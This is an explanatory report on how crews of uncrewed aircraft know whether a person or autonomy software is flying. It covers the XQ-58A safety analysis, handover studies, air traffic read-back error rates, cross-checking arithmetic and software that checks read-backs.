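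A guard on the condition lever could help prevent that slip, provided the crew could still move the lever when an engine fails or catches fire. Locking it during flight would therefore be dangerous. Requiring a second action, such as lifting a catch, would take perhaps a second longer and interrupt a pilot who had reached for the wrong control. On the Seychelles aircraft, stopping the engine took only one movement, while lowering the landing gear took two steps, and the wheels stayed up because the pilot forgot the second.

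## Unclear signs of whether the person or the autonomy is in control

A remote pilot who knows what every lever does can still make mistakes, because software may be flying the aircraft at that moment. On some uncrewed aircraft, control passes between the remote pilot, a conventional autopilot and a newer kind of software, usually called an agent, that chooses its own manoeuvres. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, counts these changes of control among the most demanding events in supervision. They can cause mode errors, and someone who has only been watching is "out of the loop" and slow to step in.

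### Enabled, requesting and in command

An agent takes control in stages. In Bowers and Thomas's diagram of the XQ-58A, the remote pilot enables autonomy mode, which allows the agent to fly but doesn't yet put it in control. The agent then sends a request for control to the aircraft's flight computer, which returns its consent. After that, the agent's commands for roll, throttle and how hard to pull up can move the control surfaces.

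A light that depends only on the mode looks the same at nearly every stage. The table shows how such a light would behave on a simplified aircraft of this kind.

| What is happening | "Autonomy" light | What is flying the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Mode off | Off | Remote pilot or autopilot |
| Mode on, agent has not requested control | On | Remote pilot or autopilot |
| Agent has requested control, flight computer has not consented | On | Remote pilot or autopilot |
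| Flight computer has consented, agent is sending commands | On | Agent |
| Agent has shut itself off, mode still on | On | Depends on the design: a recovery script, the autopilot or nothing |

The autonomy mode light can mislead a pilot. Suppose the autopilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and at 5,000 feet the pilot enables autonomy mode, expecting the agent to level off at 4,000. The light comes on and the pilot turns to the radio. If the flight computer did not accept the mode change, the autopilot keeps descending, passes 4,000 feet after 30 seconds and reaches sea level two minutes later.

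Pilots can also make the opposite error and believe that the autonomy has given up control when it hasn't. When the pilot moves the stick and the aircraft does something else, the pilot naturally concludes that the link or the console has failed. At Nogales, the crew wrongly decided that a working console had frozen and switched off the radio link they needed.

Airliners have the same problem with much simpler automation. In July 2013 a Boeing 777, Asiana flight 214, hit the sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco. Thomas, the MIT engineer who worked on the XQ-58A analysis, outlines the sequence in training slides and warns that his outline oversimplifies it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle switched to a mode called "HOLD", in which it leaves the levers where they are. When the pilot later raised the nose to slow the descent,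 the autothrottle added no thrust. It was still on, but neither it nor the crew was controlling the speed. The pilot had also asked for both flight directors, which display steering guidance, to be turned off. The other pilot replied "okay" but left one on. With both off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed.

### The analysis before the XQ-58A flight

In flights against simulated opponents, a pilot can't judge from the aircraft's movements whether a machine-learning agent is in control, because a sudden hard turn may be exactly what the agent should be doing. The XQ-58A first flew under such agents on 25 July 2023, for three hours from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had trained the agents by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The preparation included millions of hours of simulation,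 according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. On a second flight on 22 August, the software flew against simulated opponents, as King reported in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing*.

Before the first flight, Bowers, the lead test engineer, and Thomas analysed the aircraft and its crew with STPA. The remote pilot and autonomy operator acknowledged the test conductor's spoken orders. A chase pilot flying alongside in a crewed aircraft reported weather and other traffic by voice. The test relied on three layers of protection.

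- The aircraft clipped each of the agent's commands to a minimum and maximum, and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went outside set limits.
- The agent had learned in simulation to stay within the limits, and would disable itself if it exceeded them.
- The crew had a briefing on unsafe things the agent might do. The remote pilot could disable it at any time, and the test rules called for this if the aircraft broke any limit.

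The third layer depends most on a person knowing what is flying the aircraft. Sending "disable" is safe whether or not the agent is in control, but the pilot then has to know when to start flying.

The team did the analysis in three sessions. The first included training and four days of work on the aircraft without the agent, the second was five days on the aircraft and the agent together, and the third was two more days using more detail about the agent. The team treated the agent as a black box that might do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards would be enough.

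They found three gaps. One, already described, was that the command limits let through dangerous combinations and growing oscillations. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to block unsafe manoeuvres.

The crew also couldn't easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the automatic shut-off acted. Testers normally check such a device by setting an artificial limit well inside the safe range, such as a "floor" at 10,000 feet, and flying through it. On this aircraft they would have had to fly to the real limit and rely on an untested device to act there. Bowers and Thomas asked for adjustable limits and for testers to join the design work earlier.

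The remote pilot's display did not directly show the agent's status or actions. It showed whether autonomy mode was on, but the mode could be on without the agent being in control. The recommendation was to give the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

The autonomy operator already had the missing information. The remote pilot, who would have to take over, had to ask for it, and the answer might be out of date by the time it came.

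MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, which summarises the full paper, describes "potentially catastrophic scenarios" in which people were confused about whether the pilot or the autonomy had control. To make the handover safe, a script levelled the wings, brought the nose level and steadied the speed before giving the aircraft to the remote pilot. According to the summary, the script introduced risks that nobody had foreseen. One might be that levelling the wings would interrupt a turn away from the chase aircraft.

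These scenarios come from an analysis on paper. There is no report that the crew lost track of who was flying on either flight, and the two people who judged the method effective were the test's lead engineer and a specialist in the method. But the display gap is visible in the diagram of who receives what, so it doesn't depend on their judgement. The handover problem also counted as a new finding, even though the usual airworthiness and safety assessments had finished by then.

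Test teams can work around a gap like this with procedures. For example, the autonomy operator could announce every change of control, and the remote pilot could keep both hands off the stick until the announcement. Bowers and Thomas accept that added procedures can reduce the risk but call them "heavy handed", and describe some of the fixes as "band-aids" that the team needed because the design was already set. They recommend doing the analysis during design. That seems right for this gap in particular, since adding one word to a screen takes little work then, while a procedure takes up radio time on every flight.

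The gap has an organisational cause too. One programme built the aircraft and a separate one built the agents, and they came together late, so a display designed for the aircraft could easily end up showing the aircraft's mode and nothing about the agent. Newer aircraft still divide the software. On the YFQ-42A, the autopilot software is separate from the mission autonomy software made by Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. This separation can help keep a fault in one program from spreading to the other, but somebody has to design the display that shows which program is flying.

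### Ribbit's safety pilots

A safety pilot aboard the aircraft is much better placed to take control than the XQ-58A's remote pilot. Wang and colleagues report that in about 200 hours of Ribbit's tests between 2021 and 2023, the safety pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch during take-off and landing, but not while taxiing or cruising. Keeping a hand there saves the time needed to reach for the switch. Pressing it also makes it clear that the pilot is in control, provided the software always disengages.

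Just after lift-off, the software had to switch from its rules for steering along the runway to its rules for a full-power climb. Any sudden nose-down movement at that moment raised the pilots' stress and distrust, even if it was safe. The pilots got some of the information a display might have given them by feeling the aircraft move when the software switched, but they had to guess whether the movement was normal.

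Pilots also took over for reasons other than safety. Some preferred to taxi by hand because the software accelerated and braked too gently for them. During flights that shook the aircraft to measure its stability, they accepted bigger and faster movements when they were flying, although they knew the software had finer control. In cruise, the software held its path more precisely than the pilots could, and their trust in it slowly grew. That trust is reasonable, but it means the pilot's hand is away from the switch for most of the flight. Cruise is therefore when a pilot would most likely be unready for an agent that hands back control without warning.

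The study relies on trust ratings that its five participants gave afterwards. It also doesn't compare displays, so it can't show whether a better display would have changed what the pilots did. Most of its authors work for Ribbit.

### Noticing that control has changed

A correct status display only partly solves the problem, because people miss changes on it. When an autopilot mode changes, a green box briefly appears around it on an airliner's main flight display. In Boeing's research, pilots missed 30 to 40% of these changes (AeroSafety World, 2008).

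Pilots may not notice the effects of a wrong mode either. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) had airline pilots fly simulated approaches in which they commanded a flight path angle. On one approach, the experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode instead, which made the aircraft descend too fast. Investigators had suspected the same confusion in the 1992 Strasbourg crash. Ten of the 12 pilots didn't detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off its path. Both results concern older cockpits, but the pilots were trained and had displays meant to show what they missed.

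There is little direct evidence from drones. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) studied certified drone pilots on regular test flights between hospitals and other medical sites in New York State. It found few differences in the pilots' situational awareness as the level of autonomy rose, but the sample was small and the pilots were similar to one another. Most experiments on how warnings and handover design affect takeover have been done with cars.

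*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared two ways of dividing the work in a partly automated car. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation act on the steering wheel together, so the driver feels what the automation is doing. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. When the automation failed without warning, drivers with shared control reacted significantly faster and kept a longer margin before a collision. A remote pilot on a satellite link couldn't share a stick this way because the forces would arrive late. The result still suggests that a person who has been operating the controls alongside the automation has less to work out when it fails.

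If control has to transfer completely, the warning should come early. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026) reviews driving studies in which more time led to more accurate takeovers, and signals that combined sight and sound worked better than either alone. Telling drivers which action to take made them faster, while telling them more about the hazard improved their awareness, as measured by where they looked.

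The time a supervisor needs to take over depends heavily on the vehicle. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of autonomous ships, cites early experiments on highly automated river vessels in which people could need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. A cargo aircraft at 160 knots covers about 1.6 kilometres in 20 seconds. When an agent gives up control near the ground or in a crowded airport circuit, a person may therefore not have taken over yet. The agent needs a safe fallback behaviour until the person confirms that they have control, and the display has to show that the fallback is active.

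Some operators avoid the problem by never flying the aircraft by hand. At Wing, a drone delivery company, the supervising pilots can do little more than pause departures or order an aircraft to land. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), these pilots answered 18 questions about the situation in each trial and got more than 92% right. The questions were probably easier than those facing an XQ-58A pilot, and the trials left out the order to land. Even so, the arrangement removes most of the doubt about who is flying, because the drone always flies itself.

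### Whether more information adds workload

The usual objection to richer displays is that a busy supervisor has no attention to spare for them, and some evidence supports this. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which concerns people controlling drones, describes an earlier study of warnings. Participants liked an early warning with an explanation best, but they preferred an early warning with no explanation to an explanation that arrived together with the request to take over. People need time to process an explanation, and they don't have that time at the moment of takeover.

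In experiments on routine decisions, by contrast, people used automation more accurately when it showed more of its reasoning. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions in which they chose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the screen showed little more than how important each factor was. For the other half, it also showed how the software had calculated its scores and what it had taken into account.

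| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The extra information made the students slightly faster and slightly reduced their workload, probably because it spared them mental arithmetic. At these rates, they would make about four more correct choices in 100 missions, nearly all from accepting correct recommendations more often. They accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations, whichever display they had.

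*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments on automation transparency and found that, on average, more information made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. However, it made them no better at rejecting wrong advice and more inclined to agree with the software, which is a more serious worry than workload. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the information from the recommendation and found that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. People seem to use the detail more to reassure themselves than to look for mistakes.

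A label showing the software's confidence didn't help either. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft told some of the students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students rejected 74% of wrong advice marked "somewhat" but only 64% of wrong advice marked "highly", and overall they did no better than students who saw no label. A green "agent healthy" light at a control station could similarly make the supervisor less watchful when the light is wrong.

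None of these experiments tested a display showing who is in control. The participants were mostly students, and they had a single task, with no radio to answer or second aircraft to watch. The results don't show that a supervisor at a full control station could take in the same amount of detail.

Warning people by touch can spare their eyes. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 participants used a vest that vibrated on the side from which a hazard was approaching a simulated car or drone. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and their workload no higher. But awareness also rose when the screens were off and they had only the vest. Since these were self-ratings, the vest may have raised participants' confidence more than their knowledge. Watching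 the drone was harder than watching the car, perhaps because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight on the ground.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose when to open a more detailed display, but having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants chose the fuller display on only 41% of missions, and in the second experiment 21 of 88 never chose it. They opened it more often for missions that seemed difficult, but not for missions labelled high-risk.

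The objection about workload applies much more to explanations than to status. The supervisor always needs to know which of "agent flying", "pilot flying" and "changing over" applies, and can read the label at a glance, so it belongs on the main display and not on a page that a quarter of users might never open. The label should show whose commands are reaching the control surfaces. On an aircraft like the XQ-58A, the flight computer already has this information because it decides whether to give the agent control.

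## Read-back and radio confirmation: what they catch and what they miss

A display can show whose commands are reaching the control surfaces without showing whether they are the commands the crew agreed on. The agreed value often starts as speech, from an air traffic controller or a test conductor, and the usual safeguard is for the listener to read it back. Researchers have measured how well this works using about 200 hours of air traffic control recordings, though these cover ordinary air traffic, not control rooms for uncrewed aircraft.

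### The four steps of a read-back

A controller who wants Cargo 1 at 5,000 feet says "Cargo 1, climb and maintain five thousand". The pilot repeats the altitude and the call sign, which is the read-back. The controller compares the read-back with the instruction, which is the hear-back, and corrects any difference. After a correction, the pilot should read back the corrected instruction.

A pilot who reads back a different altitude from the one assigned has made a read-back error, and a controller who doesn't correct it has made a hear-back error. If the controller chose the wrong altitude, an accurate read-back can still confirm it.

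According to AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, FAA guidance says pilots in the United States "should" read back altitudes, headings and runways as a double check, while controllers must, under their rulebook, make sure each read-back is correct.

A controller who hears a correct read-back usually says nothing, so the pilot can't tell whether the controller checked the number or was distracted. QGroundControl is ambiguous in the same way when it shows nothing after an aircraft accepts a command.

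### Three ways to confirm one wrong entry

In a control room, entering a value takes more steps. The test conductor calls it out, an operator types it, the station sends it and the aircraft stores it. A spoken acknowledgement, like those the XQ-58A crew gave, can mean anything from "I heard you" to "the aircraft has it". If it means only that the operator heard the value, it won't catch a typing error.

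Suppose an aircraft is flying at 3,000 feet over the sea. The conductor calls for 5,000 feet, and the operator types 500.

If the operator repeats what they heard, the read-back checks their hearing but not what they entered. They say "five thousand", the conductor agrees, and the aircraft still descends according to the mistyped value.

If an operator who meant to type 5,000 has typed 500, reading the field aloud before pressing "send" lets the conductor hear "five hundred" and stop them. This works only if the operator reads what is on the screen. They can glance at 500 and still say "five thousand", so it is safer to read the digits one at a time. Because the check happens before the command is sent, it can't show what the software does with the entry or whether the command arrives.

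In the third version, somebody reads out the target altitude that the aircraft itself reports. If a safety pilot is aboard, they can read it from the flight display and radio it down. If nobody is aboard, a second person at the station can read it from the data the aircraft sends back. Hearing "target five hundred" exposes the slip, and hearing "target three thousand" shows that the new command has not taken effect.

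| What went wrong | Repeating what was heard | Reading what was typed | Reading what the aircraft reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator heard 9,000 instead of 5,000 | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Operator typed 500 instead of 5,000 | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Field padded, clipped or converted the number | Misses | Misses, unless the field shows the converted value | Catches |
| Command never reached the aircraft | Misses | Misses | Catches |
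| Operator had another aircraft selected | Misses | Misses, unless the operator also reads the aircraft's name | Catches, if somebody reads the intended aircraft's report |
| Conductor called the wrong altitude | Misses | Misses | Misses |

"Catches" here means that the error becomes audible. Somebody still has to notice it.

The third version has two weaknesses. First, a station may fill its "target" box with the number the operator typed, so a crew that believes it is reading the aircraft's report is repeating the second version. Second, the check comes after the aircraft has started to act. At 1,000 feet per minute, an aircraft that has wrongly begun to descend loses about 170 feet in the ten seconds it takes to read the target, compare it and object. That loss is acceptable at 3,000 feet but may not be at 300, and the check is useless for a command to stop the engine.

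A crew can cover both weaknesses by reading the typed value before sending and the aircraft's value afterwards. A better design would have the aircraft store the new target, report it back and wait for a separate "execute" command. The crew could then check the aircraft's own copy before the aircraft acted on it. This adds one more trip over the link, which may take too long for an urgent turn away from traffic.

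### What controllers catch

The published counts come from the simplest form of read-back, in which a pilot repeats what they heard. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993), a study for the FAA, covers 47 hours of tape from eight centres that handle aircraft between airports. A former controller and three pilots reviewed the tapes. Controllers issued 3,576 clearances (instructions such as a new altitude or radio frequency). Pilots read back 27 of them wrongly, and controllers missed three of those errors.

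One of the three was serious. A controller cleared an aircraft down to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller replied with the local air pressure setting without correcting the altitude. In another, the pilot got two numbers wrong in one read-back. The controller corrected the second, which was the last thing the pilot had said, but missed the first, where the pilot had read back a speed of 200 knots as 300.

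Controllers did less well elsewhere. They missed 7 of 19 wrong read-backs at ten airport towers (Cardosi, 1994, *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*) and 32 of 81 in the busy airspace around airports (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996, *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*). The newest count is small. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) found nine wrong read-backs in ten hours of tape from June 2016, and controllers didn't correct two of them.

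| Recordings | Clearances | Wrong read-backs | Missed by the controller | Left uncorrected per 10,000 clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports (Cardosi) | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) | 8 |
| Towers (Cardosi) | 8,444 | 19 (0.23%) | 7 (37%) | 8 |
| Approach and departure (Cardosi and colleagues) | 9,409 | 81 (0.86%) | 32 (40%) | 34 |
| Kansas City, between airports (Lennertz and colleagues) | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) | 17 |

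In total, controllers missed 44 of 136 wrong read-backs, or about a third. The separate percentages are less reliable because the samples are small. With 3 misses in 27, the true share could be anything from about 2% to nearly 30%, and with 2 in 9 it could be as high as 60%. The table is therefore not good evidence that Kansas City's controllers had become worse at catching wrong read-backs since 1993.

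The share of wrong read-backs depends heavily on what counts as wrong. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) analysed 51 hours of busy traffic from 2006 and found substituted or transposed content in 151 of 3,799 read-backs (4.0%), about five times Cardosi's rate for the same kind of airspace. The heavier traffic may explain part of the gap, but the detailed scoring guide, which classified nine kinds of altitude error, probably explains more. A further 67% of read-backs only left something out. These omissions rarely matter, as the missing item is usually a word such as "point" in a radio frequency.

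*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of approach control with results even further from the rest. In that study, pilots got 6% of read-backs wrong and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. The researchers who ran it thought their different method might explain the figures. Controllers may also hear a trivial error and decide not to use radio time to correct it, so a stricter definition of error tends to raise the apparent miss rate.

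None of these counts includes the error that matters most at a keyboard, which is reading a value back correctly and then entering a different one. Cardosi and colleagues found one example, in which a pilot read back a new radio frequency correctly but dialled the wrong one. They discovered the error only because the pilot called back to ask for the frequency again. If the pilot had made the same mistake with an altitude, the tape would have recorded an exchange with no errors.

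### Which errors get past the listener

In approach control, controllers missed 3 of 14 wrong altitudes but 16 of 29 wrong headings. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch wrong altitudes and frequencies more easily because they assign the same ones over and over. A heading can be almost anything, so a wrong one doesn't sound odd.

Familiarity can also hide errors, because people tend to hear what they expect. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot read back 310 as the speed and 210 as the heading, and the controller did not correct it. The read-back had both numbers in the right order, and both ended in "ten". For a test conductor, the lesson is to say what each number refers to, such as heading or speed, and to listen for that word as carefully as for the digits.

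Long messages account for a disproportionate share of read-back errors. Between airports, about 4% of clearances had five or more pieces of information, but these produced 26% of the wrong read-backs. In approach control, messages with four or more pieces accounted for 26% of read-backs and 51% of the errors. Cardosi recommends no more than four pieces in an unexpected call, and Prinzo and colleagues recommend no more than three topics. A test conductor, who can usually choose when to speak, could reasonably aim for one value per call.

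Read-back can catch errors only if pilots repeat the clearance. In the 1993 recordings, pilots repeated only part of 12% of clearances, answered 6% with just an acknowledgement such as "roger", and did not answer 3%. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full read-backs in approach control rose from 60% in the 1996 study to more than 82% in 2004.

Call signs are the weakest part of the exchange. In approach control, pilots answered 79 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 53% of those differences went uncorrected. Most did no harm because the right aircraft was answering. But in one case a controller told flight 203 to turn left and descend to 11,000 feet, and flight 785 of the same airline accepted the instruction. A supervisor who sends Cargo 1's altitude to Cargo 2 makes the same error from the sending end, and a confirmation of "five thousand, checked"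 would not reveal it because it doesn't name the aircraft.

### How often a missed error does harm

Most uncorrected read-back errors have no consequences. Chen and colleagues attributed 129 runway incursions (aircraft on a runway without permission) over six years to missed read-back errors. Using estimates of how many such errors were missed at US towers, they calculated one incursion for every 163,000 missed errors.

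That figure probably understates the risk. It is based on one read-back error per hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, and reproducing it requires errors to occur at that rate at every tower, day and night. If towers were quieter at night, there would be fewer errors for the same 129 incursions, so the risk per error would be higher. The 129 is also an extrapolation from a subset of the incidents.

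The comparison with uncrewed aircraft also needs care, because a remote pilot with a wrong altitude has fewer other chances to catch the error. At an airport, a pilot who misheard can look out of the window before crossing a runway, and a controller can see the aircraft move. Remote pilots therefore have to rely more on the confirmation itself.

Sending instructions as text avoids mishearing. Lennertz and colleagues found that eight of the nine errors in their study were misheard radio frequencies, and they expected US controllers' new text link to remove read-back and hear-back errors for the messages it carried. They noted that a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can misread a correct one. Some aircraft can load the received value with one or two button presses, so the pilot doesn't have to retype it.

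### Pointing, calling and a second pair of eyes

Airline crews and railway workers use spoken checks that are closer to console work, because the checks cover setting a control as well as hearing an instruction.

In US airlines' altitude-awareness programmes, the pilot who sets a new altitude points at the number in the window and says it aloud. The other pilot then looks at the window, points and repeats the number. This is the second version of the confirmation, in which somebody reads the entered value. Robert Sumwalt, then an airline captain, argued for it in *Altitude Awareness Programs Can Reduce Altitude Deviations* (1995). Airline experience of this kind is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a programme includes training and publicity as well as the new call, and any of the three could make crews more careful.

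A better-controlled result comes from Japanese railways, where train drivers point at a signal or gauge and call out its state, even when they are alone. In a 1994 trial by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, people pressing buttons chose the wrong one 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor called. Calling alone cut this to 1.0%, pointing alone to 1.5%, and doing both to 0.38%, about a sixth of the original rate. Pointing makes people look at the control they are about to use, which someone acting from habit fails to do.

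Pressing the right button in a short laboratory task is easier than running a control station, and a gesture repeated hundreds of times can become a habit. Pointing and calling also checks only the operator's action, so it can't reveal a lost command. But it takes about a second and needs no second person, and the slips it targets resemble those of the MQ-9 pilots who pulled the condition lever when they meant to move the flaps.

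There is little good evidence that adding a second person helps when both people rely on the same automation. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested professional pilots in a simulator where the automation sometimes failed or gave false information. Crews of two were about as likely as single pilots to miss the failures or follow the false information. Neither training about the problem nor on-screen prompts to verify made a difference. After a false engine-fire warning, some crews remembered supporting signs of fire that had never appeared.

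The result shows that two people looking at the same misleading display can fail together. Those crews were checking automation rather than each other's typing, so the result doesn't show that a second person is useless at catching a dropped digit.

### The arithmetic of a second check

If an operator enters a wrong value with probability *p*, and the check misses a wrong value with probability *m*, the chance that an entry is wrong and goes undetected is *pm*. For example, if an operator gets 10 values wrong in 1,000 and the check misses one error in ten, one wrong value in 1,000 remains.

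The value of *m* depends on the kind of error as well as on the checker. Suppose that in 1,000 commands the operator mishears 8 and mistypes 10 others, and that the listener misses a third of the errors they could hear. If the operator repeats what they heard, the listener can catch only the mishearings. About 3 of those go uncaught, along with all 10 typing errors, for a total of 13. If the operator reads out the typed value, the listener can catch both kinds of error, and 6 of the 18 go uncaught. Reading out the typed value therefore more than halves the number of uncaught errors, even though the listener is no more accurate.

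People often misuse the formula by taking *m* from a test in which the checker worked alone and alert. In a real crew, whatever led the operator to accept the wrong value may lead the checker to accept it too. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power stations defines five levels of dependence between two people's tasks, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails when the first already has. The last two columns below apply the formulas to an operator who gets 10 values in 1,000 wrong and a checker who would miss one error in ten if working independently.

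| Dependence on the first person | Chance that the checker misses the error | With *m* = 0.1 | Wrong values left in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *m* | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Low | (1 + 19*m*) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*m*) / 7 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + *m*) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Each formula describes a checker who goes along with the operator some of the time and checks properly the rest. The checker goes along half of the time at high dependence, one time in seven at moderate dependence, and one time in twenty at low dependence.

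More care therefore helps very little when dependence is high. Even a perfect checker, with *m* at zero, would leave 5 wrong values in 1,000, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary one. A second checker of the same kind would bring the number down to about 3, still three times as many as a single independent checker leaves. A test team with one spare person would do better to give that person a different source of information than to have them watch the operator.

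Swain and Guttmann chose the five levels of dependence by judgement, and nobody can measure whether a particular crew is at "moderate" or "high", so the formulas are useful for comparing arrangements but should not be used to certify one. The miss rates from the air traffic recordings don't need adjusting for dependence, because they come from real errors and already include any effect of the controllers' expectations.

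Expectation is probably the main reason that people's checks in a control room aren't independent. Everyone has the test card and knows that the next altitude is 5,000, so the person reading the aircraft's target is looking for a 5. The AirAsia X first officer also expected no surprises, and missed the dropped digit. One remedy is to have someone who hasn't seen the test card read out the target the aircraft reports, while the conductor compares it with the card. The reader then doesn't expect a particular number. The conductor still knows what number to expect, but has to match a spoken number against a written one instead of recognising a familiar figure on a screen.

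A check also has to happen to be worth anything, and *m* is 1 whenever the crew skips it.

### Software that listens for wrong read-backs

Software could compare the numbers without expecting any particular answer. Chen and colleagues describe a design that transcribes both sides of the radio exchange, uses the call signs to pair each instruction with its read-back, and extracts the values. If the values differ, the software waits briefly so the controller can make the correction, then shows the two versions side by side and sounds a short tone. The retired controllers who advised on the design liked the wait but rejected a proposal that the software also suggest what to say.

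Deciding which differences between an instruction and its read-back matter is harder than comparing numbers. In 150 exchanges with ground controllers at New York's Kennedy airport, pilots often reordered or shortened instructions without harm. One controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway, and the pilot named the taxiway without saying "right". The controller didn't correct this, probably because the direction was obvious from the airport map. A software alert about the missing word would have been accurate, but the pilot and controller would probably have found it annoying.

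Most of the software's alarms would also have been false. In 1,000 read-backs with 8 errors, software that catches 80% of errors finds 6 or 7. If it also flags 2% of the correct read-backs, it adds about 20 false alarms. Judging whether controllers would keep such a system switched on therefore requires its false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate.

The best figure from real traffic is incomplete in the same way. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) reports that a European project, HAAWAII, detected 81% of read-back errors in recordings from Icelandic airspace by combining hand-written rules with a language model. Controllers miss about a third of read-back errors, so the software would help if it missed different ones. If static hides a digit from both, their misses are dependent in Swain and Guttmann's sense.

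Newer systems use large language models, with mixed results. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classified read-backs as correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or other, with 91.05% accuracy. It also produced a proper correction for 96.63% of the faulty read-backs. These results overstate its performance because the researchers made the faulty read-backs by altering correct ones, since real errors are too rare to collect in quantity, and used transcripts typed by trained controllers instead of noisy radio audio. The correction method is also simple. The software takes the controller's instruction and moves the call sign to the end, so if the controller gave the wrong altitude, the correction repeats it.

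Working from audio is much harder. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a model that takes in audio directly, and it still got about one word in six wrong on real recordings. In a separate test on 56 samples, it extracted the call sign, command and value all correctly in only 21. On a measure that counts both missed and spurious items, it scored 0.955 out of 1 for call signs but only 0.674 for values, which read-backs mainly exist to protect.

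Chung blames much of this on inconsistent labels in the test data. For instance, the model lost marks for giving "one four knots" where the label had "at one four knots", and one label described a runway 143, which can't exist. The complaint is fair, but 56 samples are too few to show how well the model would score with better labels. The paper demonstrates read-back checking on selected examples but gives no detection rate. It cites an earlier test by Pilmannová in which people judged read-backs with 95.6% accuracy and an automatic system with 59.9%.

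Conventional scoring of these systems can hide the worst failures. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious different mistakes would be, and built a score in which getting several low-risk items right can't offset one dangerous error. If a model turns "descend flight level 240" into "flight level 250", a weighted average gives it 0.68 because the rest of the instruction is right, while the new score gives it 0.02. Eight language models tested on extracting instructions scored substantially lower on the new measure than on conventional ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell from 0.308 to 0.109. Extra training that emphasised the dangerous items narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

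The researchers also built 1,000 test read-backs, 100 for each of ten types. Some contain errors, such as a wrong altitude or a confused call sign. Others are correct but include filler words or say the number in an unusual way, and a checker must accept these while still catching the errors. Some read-backs leave out a condition, such as "climb to flight level 250" when the controller said to do so before reaching a certain point. Software that only compares numbers would pass that read-back because every number in it is right.

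Language models may also be biased toward expected words. They are attractive for noisy radio partly because they use context to guess unclear words. If most aircraft at a certain point descend to 5,000 feet, a model could mistake a garbled "nine thousand" for "five thousand" and report a match. None of these tests measures how often that happens.

A control station for an uncrewed aircraft is an easier place to start. The typed value and the aircraft's reported target are already data, so the software needs speech recognition only for the conductor's call, which comes from a few known voices on a good microphone. If the planned values are in a file, the software can compare them with the aircraft's reported target using simple arithmetic, which would catch the 500 typed for 5,000 every time. It would then need speech recognition mainly for changes to the plan, such as an unexpected instruction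 from a controller.

### Software that speaks to the operator

An aircraft's software could also read back each command in a synthetic voice, such as "Cargo 1, target five hundred feet", so that an operator looking at another screen would still hear it.

Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2021), in *Can we talk*, tested a speaking software teammate with 24 people on a computer task. Adding a voice to the graphics significantly improved their performance and their sense of working in a team. The voice spoke about once a minute, usually with two items of information per message. Its messages were acknowledgements, information, warnings and advice.

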